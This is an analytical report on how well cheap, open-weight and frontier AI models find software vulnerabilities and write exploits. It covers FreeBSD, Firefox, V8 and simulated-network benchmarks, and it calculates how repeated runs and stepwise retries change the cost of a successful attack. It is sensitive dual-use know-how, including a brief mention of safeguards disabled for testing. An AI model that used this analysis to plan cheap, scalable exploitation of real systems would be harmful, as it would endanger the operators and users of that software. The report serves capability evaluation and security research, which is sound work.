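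Their choice of CVEs that models found in only some runs favours repetition, because it excludes bugs that no model ever finds. In an ordinary collection, such bugs could make a 90% target impossible at any price. HoF-Bench did not use this filter, and its 80 runs per CVE, across all models and both conditions, together found 85 of the 95 CVEs, just short of 90%. The filter also excludes bugs that models find every time, for which a single run is enough.

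The mix contains different models, and each of its runs is probably much cheaper, so the difference between $41 and $1 does not measure the value of variety alone. If the strongest model had found every CVE with the same probability of about 53%, four independent runs would have met the target. Real success rates vary between CVEs, and most of the cost of repeating one model may come from the few that it rarely finds but another model finds easily.

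Evidence from outside AISLE also suggests that models complement each other. In the production codebase that Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned, 24 configurations, run twice each, together found 265 confirmed security flaws. The open-weight GLM-5.3 found the most, with 160 (60%). The combined total comes from 48 runs, so some of the gap reflects extra attempts rather than variety. Only 38 flaws (14%) were found by just one configuration, so a smaller mix might have found most of the 265.

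Changing the harness may add more than changing the model. Wu and colleagues also tested their system on wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 vulnerabilities disclosed after the version they scanned. The system found 33 with GPT-5 mini. Adding results from the open-weight Kimi-K2.5 in the same harness raised the total to 35, and adding results from three other companies' harnesses, which used GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, raised it to 43. The extra eight do not come from the harness alone, because the models also differed. None of the systems found the other 21.

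Mixing models cannot help when they all make the same mistake. All six models in the WordPress study, which came from five developers, missed the flaw in Responsive Lightbox.

### Known locations and known answers

In all of these tests, the models had help that a person searching for new bugs would have to provide or do without. HoF-Bench named the files that contained the flaw. Hacktron's pipeline had mapped the code before the models started, and its target was fairly small. In the Pillow test, rules had already reduced the program to a list of suspicious places, which omitted 16 of the 21 known vulnerabilities. A cheap model that recognises a flaw in 900 lines of code may rarely reach those lines if it has to choose them from a large project.

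The scorers in HoF-Bench, *Silent Failures* and Hacktron's test also knew which flaws they were looking for, so they could count a success if the right finding appeared anywhere in a long list. Someone searching for a new bug has to work out which finding is right. The lists in HoF-Bench were short, averaging 4.1 different findings for each CVE the models found after four runs with the briefing.

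However, every task in HoF-Bench contained a known vulnerability, and most code does not. For each task, a model produced an average of about 1.7 findings that did not match the CVE, though some of these may have been other real bugs. If someone scanned 1,000 similar groups of files, ten of which contained such a vulnerability, a model with the same rates would find about five of the ten and produce roughly 1,660 other findings. It might report fewer findings in clean code, but it would still produce far more than 4.1 findings for each real bug.

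A crash check could remove most false reports of memory errors, but HoF-Bench, *Silent Failures*, Hacktron's test and the Pillow test did not use one as their main test. It would also make each run harder, because the model would have to build an input that triggers the flaw. HoF-Bench required only a correct description of the flaw, so some of its successful runs would fail a crash check. A confirmed bug could therefore take many more cheap runs than these results suggest.

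## Searching a whole codebase when the location is unknown

HoF-Bench and similar tests gave the models a list of files to read. Someone searching for a new bug has no such list and must pay for the model to examine many places where nothing is wrong. Each of those places also gives the model another chance to report a bug that does not exist.

### How location changes the arithmetic

A model searching a large program finds a bug only if it reads the faulty code and recognises the flaw. Suppose one file out of 1,000 is faulty, and a cheap model recognises the flaw in half of the runs in which it reads that file. If it reads ten files chosen at random in each run, it has a 1% chance of reading the faulty file and a 0.5% chance of finding the bug. Reaching a 95% chance of finding the bug would take about 600 runs, or 6,000 file readings.

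Going through the files in order is more efficient. Five passes over the whole program take 5,000 readings and find the bug 97% of the time. If the searcher had known which file was faulty, five readings of it would have given the same chance.

False reports multiply in the same way. If the model makes a false report on 2% of harmless files, one pass over the 1,000 files produces about 20 false reports and an average of 0.5 real ones. At that rate, one pass over the roughly 35,000 source files of the FreeBSD kernel would produce about 700 false reports.

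Real searches have been noisy too. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1:50 in Heelan's search with o3, which found a new flaw in the Linux kernel. The network company Cloudflare reports that it saw more false positives in C and C++ projects than in those written in memory-safe languages, and that findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumbered solid ones.

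### Scanning everything or ranking the files first

One way to reduce the work is to start with the files most likely to contain bugs. Carlini and colleagues had Claude rate this likelihood from 1 to 5 for every file in a project. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest rated. Giving each agent its own file also reduced how often different agents found the same bug.

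Ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which makes them less useful for choosing among thousands of candidates. Security researcher Caleb Gross described an alternative in an October 2025 talk. A model ranks the items in batches of about ten. The software reshuffles the items and repeats this several times, then drops those that usually rank low and continues with the rest. The number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of items, whereas comparing every pair would make it grow with the square of that number.

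Gross used this method on about 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel and on about 1,500 functions that had changed in a firewall update. It ranked the relevant firewall function highly, but the model could compare the functions with the manufacturer's description of the flaw. For the kernel, Gross judged the ranking by whether it resembled an expert's choices, which does not show how many faulty places it would miss. In Wu and colleagues' test on Pillow, the rules that chose places to examine missed 16 of 21 known vulnerabilities.

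In the example with 1,000 files, suppose a ranking puts the faulty file in the top 100 80% of the time. Five passes over those 100 files take 500 readings instead of 5,000 and find the bug about 78% of the time. More passes cannot raise that above 80%, because in the other 20% of cases the model never reads the faulty file.

The better strategy depends on how hard the bug is for the cheap model to detect. Suppose five passes over the whole codebase with a cheap model cost as much as one pass with a strong model over the top 100 files, which have an 80% chance of including the bug. If the bug is easy, and the cheap model detects it half the time and the strong model 90% of the time, the cheap search succeeds 97% of the time and the strong one 72%. For a subtle bug with detection rates of 1% and 50%, the success rates are 5% and 40%.

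### Small models and the Mythos bugs

In April 2026, AISLE and Semgrep tested how well other models could reproduce Claude Mythos Preview's bug finding, using two bugs that Anthropic had described on 7 April. Both companies sell security products that compete with, or build on, such models.

The FreeBSD bug, CVE-2026-4747, had been in the system's file-sharing server for 17 years. The code copied part of a network message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. The OpenBSD bug was 27 years old and harder to see. A missing check, an integer overflow and a pointer that could become null together let an attacker crash the machine.

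Within two days, AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small models could recognise the FreeBSD bug. He gave eight models, most of them open-weight, the faulty function and explained its role. He also mentioned that one length value came from the network, which was a hint to the problem. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the bug. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

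The same models did much worse on the OpenBSD function, even with a hint about overflowing numbers. GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 identified part of it. The other six failed, including Qwen3 32B, which labeled the code secure. Fort did not test whether any of these models could write a working exploit, which Mythos Preview had done.

A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test. After a reader raised this problem, Fort added a test on 9 April that ran most of the models three times each on the original function and on the fixed one. They found the bug in every run on the original, but they also reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs on the fixed version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called both versions vulnerable in all three runs, so their answers could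 not show whether the bug was present, and running them more often would not have helped.

Fort acknowledged that a real search starts with a whole codebase and no hints, and that his results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve in such a search. He argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search before a model looked at the code.

### nano-analyzer

About a week after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE released nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that searches every file in a codebase instead of choosing the most likely places first. In *System Over Model*, Fort explains that a cheap model examines each file separately. The model first writes a briefing on the file, then uses the briefing to look for bugs, and finally reviews its findings over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code for text. The scanner never runs the program, so it can't use crashes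 to confirm its findings.

Fort ran six models three times each on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD bug. The models found the bug in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the fixed file. The extra review probably explains much of the improvement on fixed code, although the two tests used partly different models. The scoring covered only the known bug, so a run could pass while making other false reports about the same file.

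Fort then ran OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort sorted them by the system's confidence score and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. He called several real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one. AISLE also used a sanitizer to produce a crash from another finding, a memory error, but FreeBSD's security team had not finished assessing it when Fort wrote.

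Model calls cost less than $100 in total for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests. That figure excludes people's time. It also isn't the cost of finding every bug in the list, because Fort didn't examine most of the surviving findings.

On OpenSSL, however, nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's main system had previously discovered, and some of the others were not found by any of the six models.

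FreeBSD later credited AISLE with finding three vulnerabilities patched on 29 April. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort attributes them to the company's own AI system and does not mention nano-analyzer. They are therefore good evidence that AISLE's commercial system can find bugs, but not that a simple scan with a small model can.

### Semgrep's test with less help

On 17 April, after nano-analyzer's release, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported that other models could not find the two Mythos bugs "without extremely revealing hints". Semgrep tested three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two it described as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). Each model ran eight times on each bug with the whole faulty file, then eight times with only the faulty function.

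Given the whole FreeBSD file, only GPT-5.4 reported the right bug as its main finding, in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven runs, but only after presenting a different problem as its main finding. For the OpenBSD file, no run identified all three parts of the flaw, though one Qwen run identified two.

The models did much better when given only the function, a difference the headline claim does not reflect. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD bug and part of how it worked in all eight runs, and Qwen did so in six. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 identified the complete flaw in one run and two of its three parts in the other seven, while Gemini missed it every time. Semgrep's written summary and published scores differ on DeepSeek, so the table gives a range for the last FreeBSD result.

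| Test | Help given | Models and runs | Found the FreeBSD bug | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | Faulty function and notes on its role | 8 models, 1 run each | 8 of 8 | 13 of 19 later runs on fixed code |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | Whole faulty file, automatic briefing and review | 6 models, 3 runs each | 13 of 18 | Known bug wrongly reported in 1 of 18 runs on fixed code; others not counted |
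| Semgrep, whole file | Faulty file and a simple request | 5 models, 8 runs each | 2 of 40 as the main finding | Another bug was the main finding in 35 of 40 runs; not checked |
| Semgrep, function | Faulty function and a simple request | 5 models, 8 runs each | 31 to 35 of 40 | Not measured on fixed code |

In the two whole-file tests, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD bug in all three runs with nano-analyzer but in only two of eight with Semgrep's simple request. Nano-analyzer's extra briefing and review may have helped, but Semgrep also scored more strictly, requiring the bug to be the main finding, while nano-analyzer could report it anywhere in a list. With so few runs, chance could also explain some of the difference.

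The two companies' results therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Many models could recognise the FreeBSD bug in a short piece of code, most missed it when given only a whole file and a simple request, and nearly all of them struggled with the OpenBSD bug. Neither company ran a cheap model and Mythos Preview on the same codebase with equal budgets. Fort also did not show where the known FreeBSD bug would have ranked among the hundreds of findings from a full scan. If it had ranked below the top 40, his review would have missed it.

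### An independent rerun of nano-analyzer

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, by a security trainer who blogs under that name, describes a test closer to a real search. It used nano-analyzer on about 50 files, including the faulty one, from the unpatched FreeBSD kernel. The models were Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b, which are open-weight and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

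Both runs missed the known bug. Gemma dismissed it on the false basis that the code checked the length. GPT-OSS-20b reported the bug, but only one of three review rounds accepted it, so the system discarded it. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant step, Gemma found the bug in all 17 scans, and GPT-OSS-20b's review kept it in 11 of 14 attempts. Two attempts would therefore usually have been enough for either model.

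Repetition did not solve the problem of false findings. Gemma's first run produced 157 candidates, and the automatic review accepted 30. clearbluejar read all 30 and found that 29 were false and one was a real defect, unrelated to the known bug. GPT-OSS-20b's run ended with 21 accepted findings, and clearbluejar described them as similarly poor.

At Gemma's rate, a scan of 35,000 files would leave about 20,000 false findings. Fort's scan of the whole kernel left only hundreds, but it used a different model. Gemma's rate also comes from 50 files in a part of the kernel that handles network requests, where suspicious-looking code is probably more common.

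In an extra review stage, the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected bug. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four. When clearbluejar gave this stage the known bug separately, it kept the bug in all five attempts. The five remaining Gemma findings still needed checking by hand. clearbluejar described them as code that an attacker could reach but that already limited the dangerous value, so the review stage may also have removed the one real defect.

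### 24 configurations on one production codebase

Galea Curmi and Wilde tested many more models on a codebase with far more bugs. The software passes requests to AI models, and their scanner used simple text patterns to select about 150 files. The 24 configurations found 265 confirmed security flaws in total, or nearly two per file. In such a codebase, choosing where to look matters much less than in the FreeBSD kernel.

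The best configuration, with GLM-5.3, found only 60.4% of the bugs in two runs. The table lists some of the models. The combined totals are calculated from each run's results and the overlap between the runs.

| Model | Flaws per run | Flaws in two runs combined | False-report rate | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 160 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 130 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
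| Qwen 3.8 27B | 96 | 130 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 129 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 111 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 105 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.5 | 63 | 12.8% | $2.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | 23 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Two runs of GLM-5.3-Flash found 129 flaws and would cost about $9 at list prices. One run of Claude Opus 5 found an average of 77 flaws and cost about $103. The models used different harness software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. The costs exclude the independent review and the work of confirming each flaw.

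Gemma was the cheapest model per flaw, at $0.01, but running it a second time added little. The first run found 19 flaws, and the second found the same 19 plus four more. At least in this test, a low price per flaw did not mean that many cheap runs would match a stronger model.

Gemma's false-report rate of 20.8% is also far below the 97% in clearbluejar's test. The codebases probably explain much of the difference, because a model that flags suspicious places will be right more often in code full of flaws than in kernel code that experts have reviewed for decades. The studies also used different scanners and different standards for accepting a finding. Galea Curmi and Wilde required an independent review by another model and a working demonstration for each new flaw. However, the software's maintainers did not confirm the full list, and Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that maintainers may consider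 some of the flaws acceptable risks.

### Extra information about the code

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested whether more information about the program would help a model find flaws. They compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of which functions call which others. The detailed prompt raised the severity-weighted score by 86% for Gemma, 36% for the open-weight GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer 2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5. This suggests that weaker models benefit more from a detailed prompt.

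The map was not the main reason. The next table separates the two changes, using the average number of confirmed flaws over two runs.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The detailed prompt helped every model, but adding the map helped only Gemma and worsened the results of the other three. The size of each effect is uncertain. With the map, for example, GLM-5.1 found 29 flaws in one run and 55 in the other.

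The researchers also gave the models 21 files of C and C++ code from CyberGym, each containing a known vulnerability, without describing the flaw. With the changed harness, Gemma's score rose from 4 to 5 files, GLM-5.1's from 8 to 10, GPT-5.5's from 14 to 15 and Composer's from 17 to 19. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. Gemma's low score is more informative, because the model missed most of the vulnerabilities even when it had the right file.

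### True findings that models rejected

In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, when the models screened their own findings, they also removed true ones before the count. In an audit of 1,232 reports that 12 of the models had explicitly rejected, 680 (55%) were judged true, 541 false and 11 uncertain.

The loss was smaller than these figures suggest because many of the rejected reports duplicated findings the models had kept. After removing duplicates, the audit found the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, about 10% of the total. These counts cover all the runs and include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

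Some models were much stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly rejected about 2% of its true findings, while the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected about 23%. DeepSeek also had the lowest false-report rate of all 24 configurations, at 5.5%, but part of that apparent accuracy came from strictness that also discarded real flaws. A second run may recover a finding that a model rejected by chance, but not one that it rejects every time.

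### IronCurtain and GLM-5.1

In the tests so far, the software selected the files each model read. IronCurtain, an open-source research system, instead lets a model direct the search. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes how a coordinating agent reads a shared journal of the investigation and decides what specialised agents should do next. These agents study the code, propose possible bugs and build small test programs to check them.

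Provos first tried the system on the OpenBSD bug, which he knew well because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug by reading the code but could not run OpenBSD to confirm it. Provos then guided the stronger Opus 4.6 until it reproduced the crash on a virtual machine. This confirmed that the bug was real but did not show that an open-weight model could find it without help.

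GLM-5.1 provided the more relevant result. Provos reports that it found a previously unknown, 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library and produced a test that confirmed the type of memory error with a sanitizer. He later used a stronger Claude model to assess the flaw's severity, so only the discovery and basic confirmation were GLM-5.1's own work.

The open-weight model, GLM-5.1, was not much cheaper to use than Sonnet. Five GLM-5.1 runs averaged 27 million tokens each, compared with about 10 million for a run with Sonnet or Opus. A run cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus, and Provos puts GLM-5.1 in the same range as Sonnet. A smaller Qwen model could not complete the process. Provos does not report how many runs failed to find a real bug or how many false findings they produced.

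All the evidence for the new flaw comes from Provos. He withheld the library's name and any CVE number while its developers prepared a fix, so outsiders could not check the crash. The internet registry APNIC republished his account in August 2026, still without those details.

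## Results checked by execution, from first crash to working exploit

Some tests score a model only by what happens when the program runs. In the easiest, the model has to trigger a bug that someone has already described. In the hardest, it has to write a working exploit, which is code that uses a bug to make a program do what an attacker wants, such as run the attacker's commands. Strong and weak models now get similar results on the easy tests but still differ widely on many of the hard ones.

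### Reproducing a described bug

CyberGym, one of the easier tests, gives a model a description of a known flaw, which the model then has to trigger. When Wang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best combination of model and harness succeeded on about 20% of the tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported success rates of 83% for that model, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one attempt at each task.

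By comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% in Ding and Wu's test, or 78.8% after they corrected for wrong bugs. Anthropic's scores include no such correction, and the two tests used different harnesses. The bugs and their fixes are public, so a newer model may have seen more of them in training. Even so, an open-weight model now does about as well on this task as the model Anthropic withheld in April. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym from its reports because its models' scores are too close to the maximum to be informative.

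All these scores are for single attempts, so they set only a minimum for how many runs of a weaker model would match one run of a stronger model. If Sonnet 4.6 had a 65% chance on every task, two runs would solve 88% of them, which is more than Mythos Preview solves in one run. If it solved the same 65% of tasks every time, more runs would not help. Its actual performance is probably somewhere between these two cases.

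CyberGym's description of the flaw is a large hint that someone looking for new bugs would not have. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E*, covers everything from discovering a flaw to patching it and includes 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

### Grading crashes by severity

Carlini and colleagues used a harder test, in which the model had to find a flaw without a description of it. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a fuzzer feeds data into a program) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a full hijack at tier 5, in which the attacker controls which instructions the program runs next.

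Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a few at tiers 3 and 4, and it fully hijacked ten fully patched programs.

With repeated runs, Opus 4.6 could plausibly match Mythos Preview's 595 simple crashes (those at the lowest two tiers). Two runs at every entry point would produce at most about 550, so Opus would need at least three, and more if it kept crashing the same programs.

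The full hijacks are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 achieved none in about 7,000 runs, which rules out an average success rate above roughly 0.04%. Mythos Preview's rate was 0.14%. On that evidence alone, four Opus runs might be enough to match one Mythos Preview run, or no number of runs might be enough. Opus reached tier 3 only once, which makes frequent success at tier 5 unlikely. However, it had only one run on each of the ten programs that Mythos Preview hijacked, so the test gives little idea of what 50 runs on each would achieve.

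By September, Anthropic was using a smaller version of the test, with about 830 entry points that had known crashing inputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model found a crash in 78.7% of its runs, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Claude Opus 5. These rates are much higher than April's, partly because Anthropic selected the entry points differently.

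The three models were therefore about equal at finding crashes, but they differed in how many targets they could fully hijack. Mythos 5.1 hijacked 17, Mythos 5 hijacked 13 and Opus 5 hijacked four. Opus 5 would need at least five runs to match Mythos 5.1, assuming that the extra runs succeeded on new targets.

### Turning Firefox crashes into exploits

Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. Anthropic then gave Opus the vulnerabilities it had reported to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits.

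Anthropic later turned this into a standard test on Firefox 147, an old version that still contains the bugs. In each run, the model receives crashes from 50 categories and starts from one of them. It has to choose a promising crash and build an exploit that copies a secret file. The test has 250 runs, five from each starting category. A run earns half marks for partial control of the program.

The test uses Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox, which normally limits what a hijacked browser process can reach. Full marks therefore do not mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer through Firefox.

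The table combines results from the two system cards and takes the April models' percentages from *Firefox 147*, a summary of the first card's charts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Partial control or better | Full exploit | Share of runs with partial control that reached a full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April) | 4.4% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
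| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 (September) | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (September) | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | at least 98.0% | 98.0% | at least 98% |

Opus 5 gained partial control almost as often as Mythos 5, but it completed the exploit much less often.

Every run has the same crashes available and any working exploit counts, so the 250 runs are close to 250 attempts at one task, and the formula for a single bug gives a reasonable estimate. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8% of runs, so it would need about 160 runs to have the 72.4% chance of success that Mythos Preview had in one. Because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice, the true number could be from about 45 to 1,300. In the September results, three runs of Opus 5 would match one run of Mythos 5, and six would match one run of Mythos 5.1.

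Even with 160 runs, Opus 4.6 would not match Mythos Preview in every respect. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could exploit four bugs, while Opus could exploit only one, and not reliably. If Mozilla had fixed that bug, more runs of Opus might never have succeeded, but Mythos Preview could still have used the other three.

Repeated runs also tended to make the same choices. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Sonnet 4.6 did better. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as good candidates but could not exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly without them. In more runs on the original set, Sonnet would probably have kept trying the same two bugs and failing.

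### Open-weight models on Chrome bugs

The Firefox comparison includes no open-weight models, but others have compared open-weight and closed models on the test from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). The test uses 41 recent bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the bug, so it does not have to find the bug itself. V8's own defences stay on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each bug, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

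The benchmark divides an exploit into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In Lee and Brumley's tests, publicly available models mostly stalled partway, while an unreleased model completed an exploit for 18 of the 41 bugs.

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, the older open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The US models completed exploits for 20 of the 41 bugs, while neither open-weight model completed any. The institutes had turned off the US models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do.

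If Kimi K3 had only one attempt at each bug, its 41 failures would rule out an average success rate above about 7%, so it would need at least ten attempts per bug to match the US models' 20 exploits. If it had several attempts at each bug, that minimum would be higher. This result cannot show whether more attempts would be enough.

Stronger models also fail often on this test. Mythos 5.1 completed an exploit in 222 of 410 runs. In half of the runs, the harness prompted it to continue if it stopped before completing an exploit. This slightly raised the average number of stages it completed, from 11.80 to 12.61.

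### Why long tasks resist repetition

An exploit takes several steps, and a run that completes all but one of them still fails. Suppose an attack has four steps and a cheap model has a 30% chance of completing each. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so the model needs about 123 attempts on average. If a check shows whether each step has worked, and the model can save its progress and retry only the step that failed, each step takes about 3.3 tries on average, and the whole attack takes about 13 tries at individual steps.

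The 123 counts whole attempts and the 13 counts single steps, and a whole attempt involves more work than one step. If each attempt stops at its first failed step, it includes about 1.4 steps on average. The 123 whole attempts therefore amount to about 175 step attempts, still 13 times as many as with separate retries.

The table shows the average number of attempts needed for one success by this weak model and by a stronger one that completes each step 80% of the time.

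| Steps in the attack | Weak model, whole attempts | Strong model, whole attempts | Weak model, steps retried separately | Strong model, steps retried separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 123 | 2.4 | 13 | 5 |
| 8 | about 15,000 | 6.0 | 27 | 10 |

For a one-step task, the weak model needs 2.7 times as many attempts as the strong one. For four steps it needs about 50 times as many, and for eight steps more than 2,500 times as many. This growing gap may help explain why models that find crashes equally often can differ so much in how often they write a full exploit. If each step can be retried separately, the ratio stays at 2.7 however long the attack is.

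The Firefox results for Opus 4.6 allow a rough version of the same calculation. The model produced about one full exploit per 125 runs. It gained at least partial control in 15.2% of runs, or about one in seven, and about one in 19 of those runs led to a full exploit. If someone could save a run at the point of partial control and retry from there, an exploit would take on average about seven attempts at the first part and 19 at the second. The 19 is very uncertain because it is based on only two full exploits.

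This calculation also assumes that every case of partial control is equally useful. Some may come from bugs that Opus could never exploit fully, and every retry from those saved steps would fail.

A model with tools already retries some failed steps within a run, so the 30% in the example is the chance of completing a step within one run, including retries. A model that notices its own mistakes gains less from outside checks than one that carries on after a failed step.

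### Which later steps a computer can check

Some later steps leave clear evidence of success. A tester can hide a secret file and see whether the exploit retrieves it, as Anthropic did with Firefox. ExploitBench's software checks every stage automatically and repeats the checks with different random memory layouts, so an address that happened to work once does not count.

*ExploitGym*, a benchmark from universities and AI companies, contains 869 known vulnerabilities and uses a new secret for each test. According to Anthropic's system card, a model then checks whether the exploit used the intended bug, because the tested models sometimes succeed through a different one.

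These checks require a copy of the target. Anyone can install a browser or an open-source program and repeat an attempt on it in private. An attacker usually has no copy of another organisation's network and learns how it is arranged only after getting in. A failed attempt there may crash a machine or alert the defenders, and the attacker may not be able to try again.

An exploit that works on a copy of the software may still fail elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues note that recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would probably break the details of their exploits. It is even harder to check whether an attack has gone unnoticed, because defenders may respond only later.

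### Attacks on simulated networks

Tests on simulated company networks measure even longer sequences of attack steps. The model usually has to combine known weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so these tests are weaker evidence of its ability to find new bugs. They are useful here because a computer can still record how far each attack gets.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack with 32 steps and about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed reports that the most capable closed models in earlier tests succeeded in six and seven of ten.

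If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it would take nine to 12 attempts to match one attempt by those models. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence, so the number of attempts required could be as low as two or as high as several hundred.

Small differences at each step can produce a gap of this size. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each one 93% of the time would finish the attack in about 10% of attempts. A model would need to complete each step 98% to 99% of the time to finish in 60% to 70% of attempts. But the later steps are longer and require more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so most of a weak model's attempts may fail at a few hard steps.

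The simulated network had no active defenders, so repeated failures carried no penalty. Strong models also have limits in such tests. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulation of industrial control systems within its token limit and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which is newer than both open-weight models in the government test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It failed every attempt at the other ten. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different assessment.

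### The Vals tests

The evaluation company Vals reported a much smaller gap in November 2026, using two simulated corporate networks it had built. In the easier scenario, the model had to break into a company's network through its public website. In the harder one, it had to break into one company's network and use that to reach another's. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report based on a WIRED article.

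In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek achieved 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian report on the same tests, describes OpenAI's 81% and DeepSeek's 73% as averages over the two scenarios. If both scenarios count equally, DeepSeek must have scored about 78% in the easier one and the OpenAI model about 75%. The OpenAI model's whole advantage therefore came from the harder scenario, which involved a longer attack, as expected from the calculation with separate steps.

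An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so one GPT-6 Sol attempt cost as much as about six to 23 DeepSeek attempts. Those extra attempts might reach the objectives DeepSeek missed if it failed at different steps each time, but probably not if it always failed at the same one. The percentage of objectives reached does not measure how often either model completed a whole attack.

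### Does exploit writing still separate the models?

The evidence that stronger models are better at writing exploits is strongest for hard software such as browsers. The V8 results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 support Dennison's view in July that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at this task. AISI warned that its earlier comparisons did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

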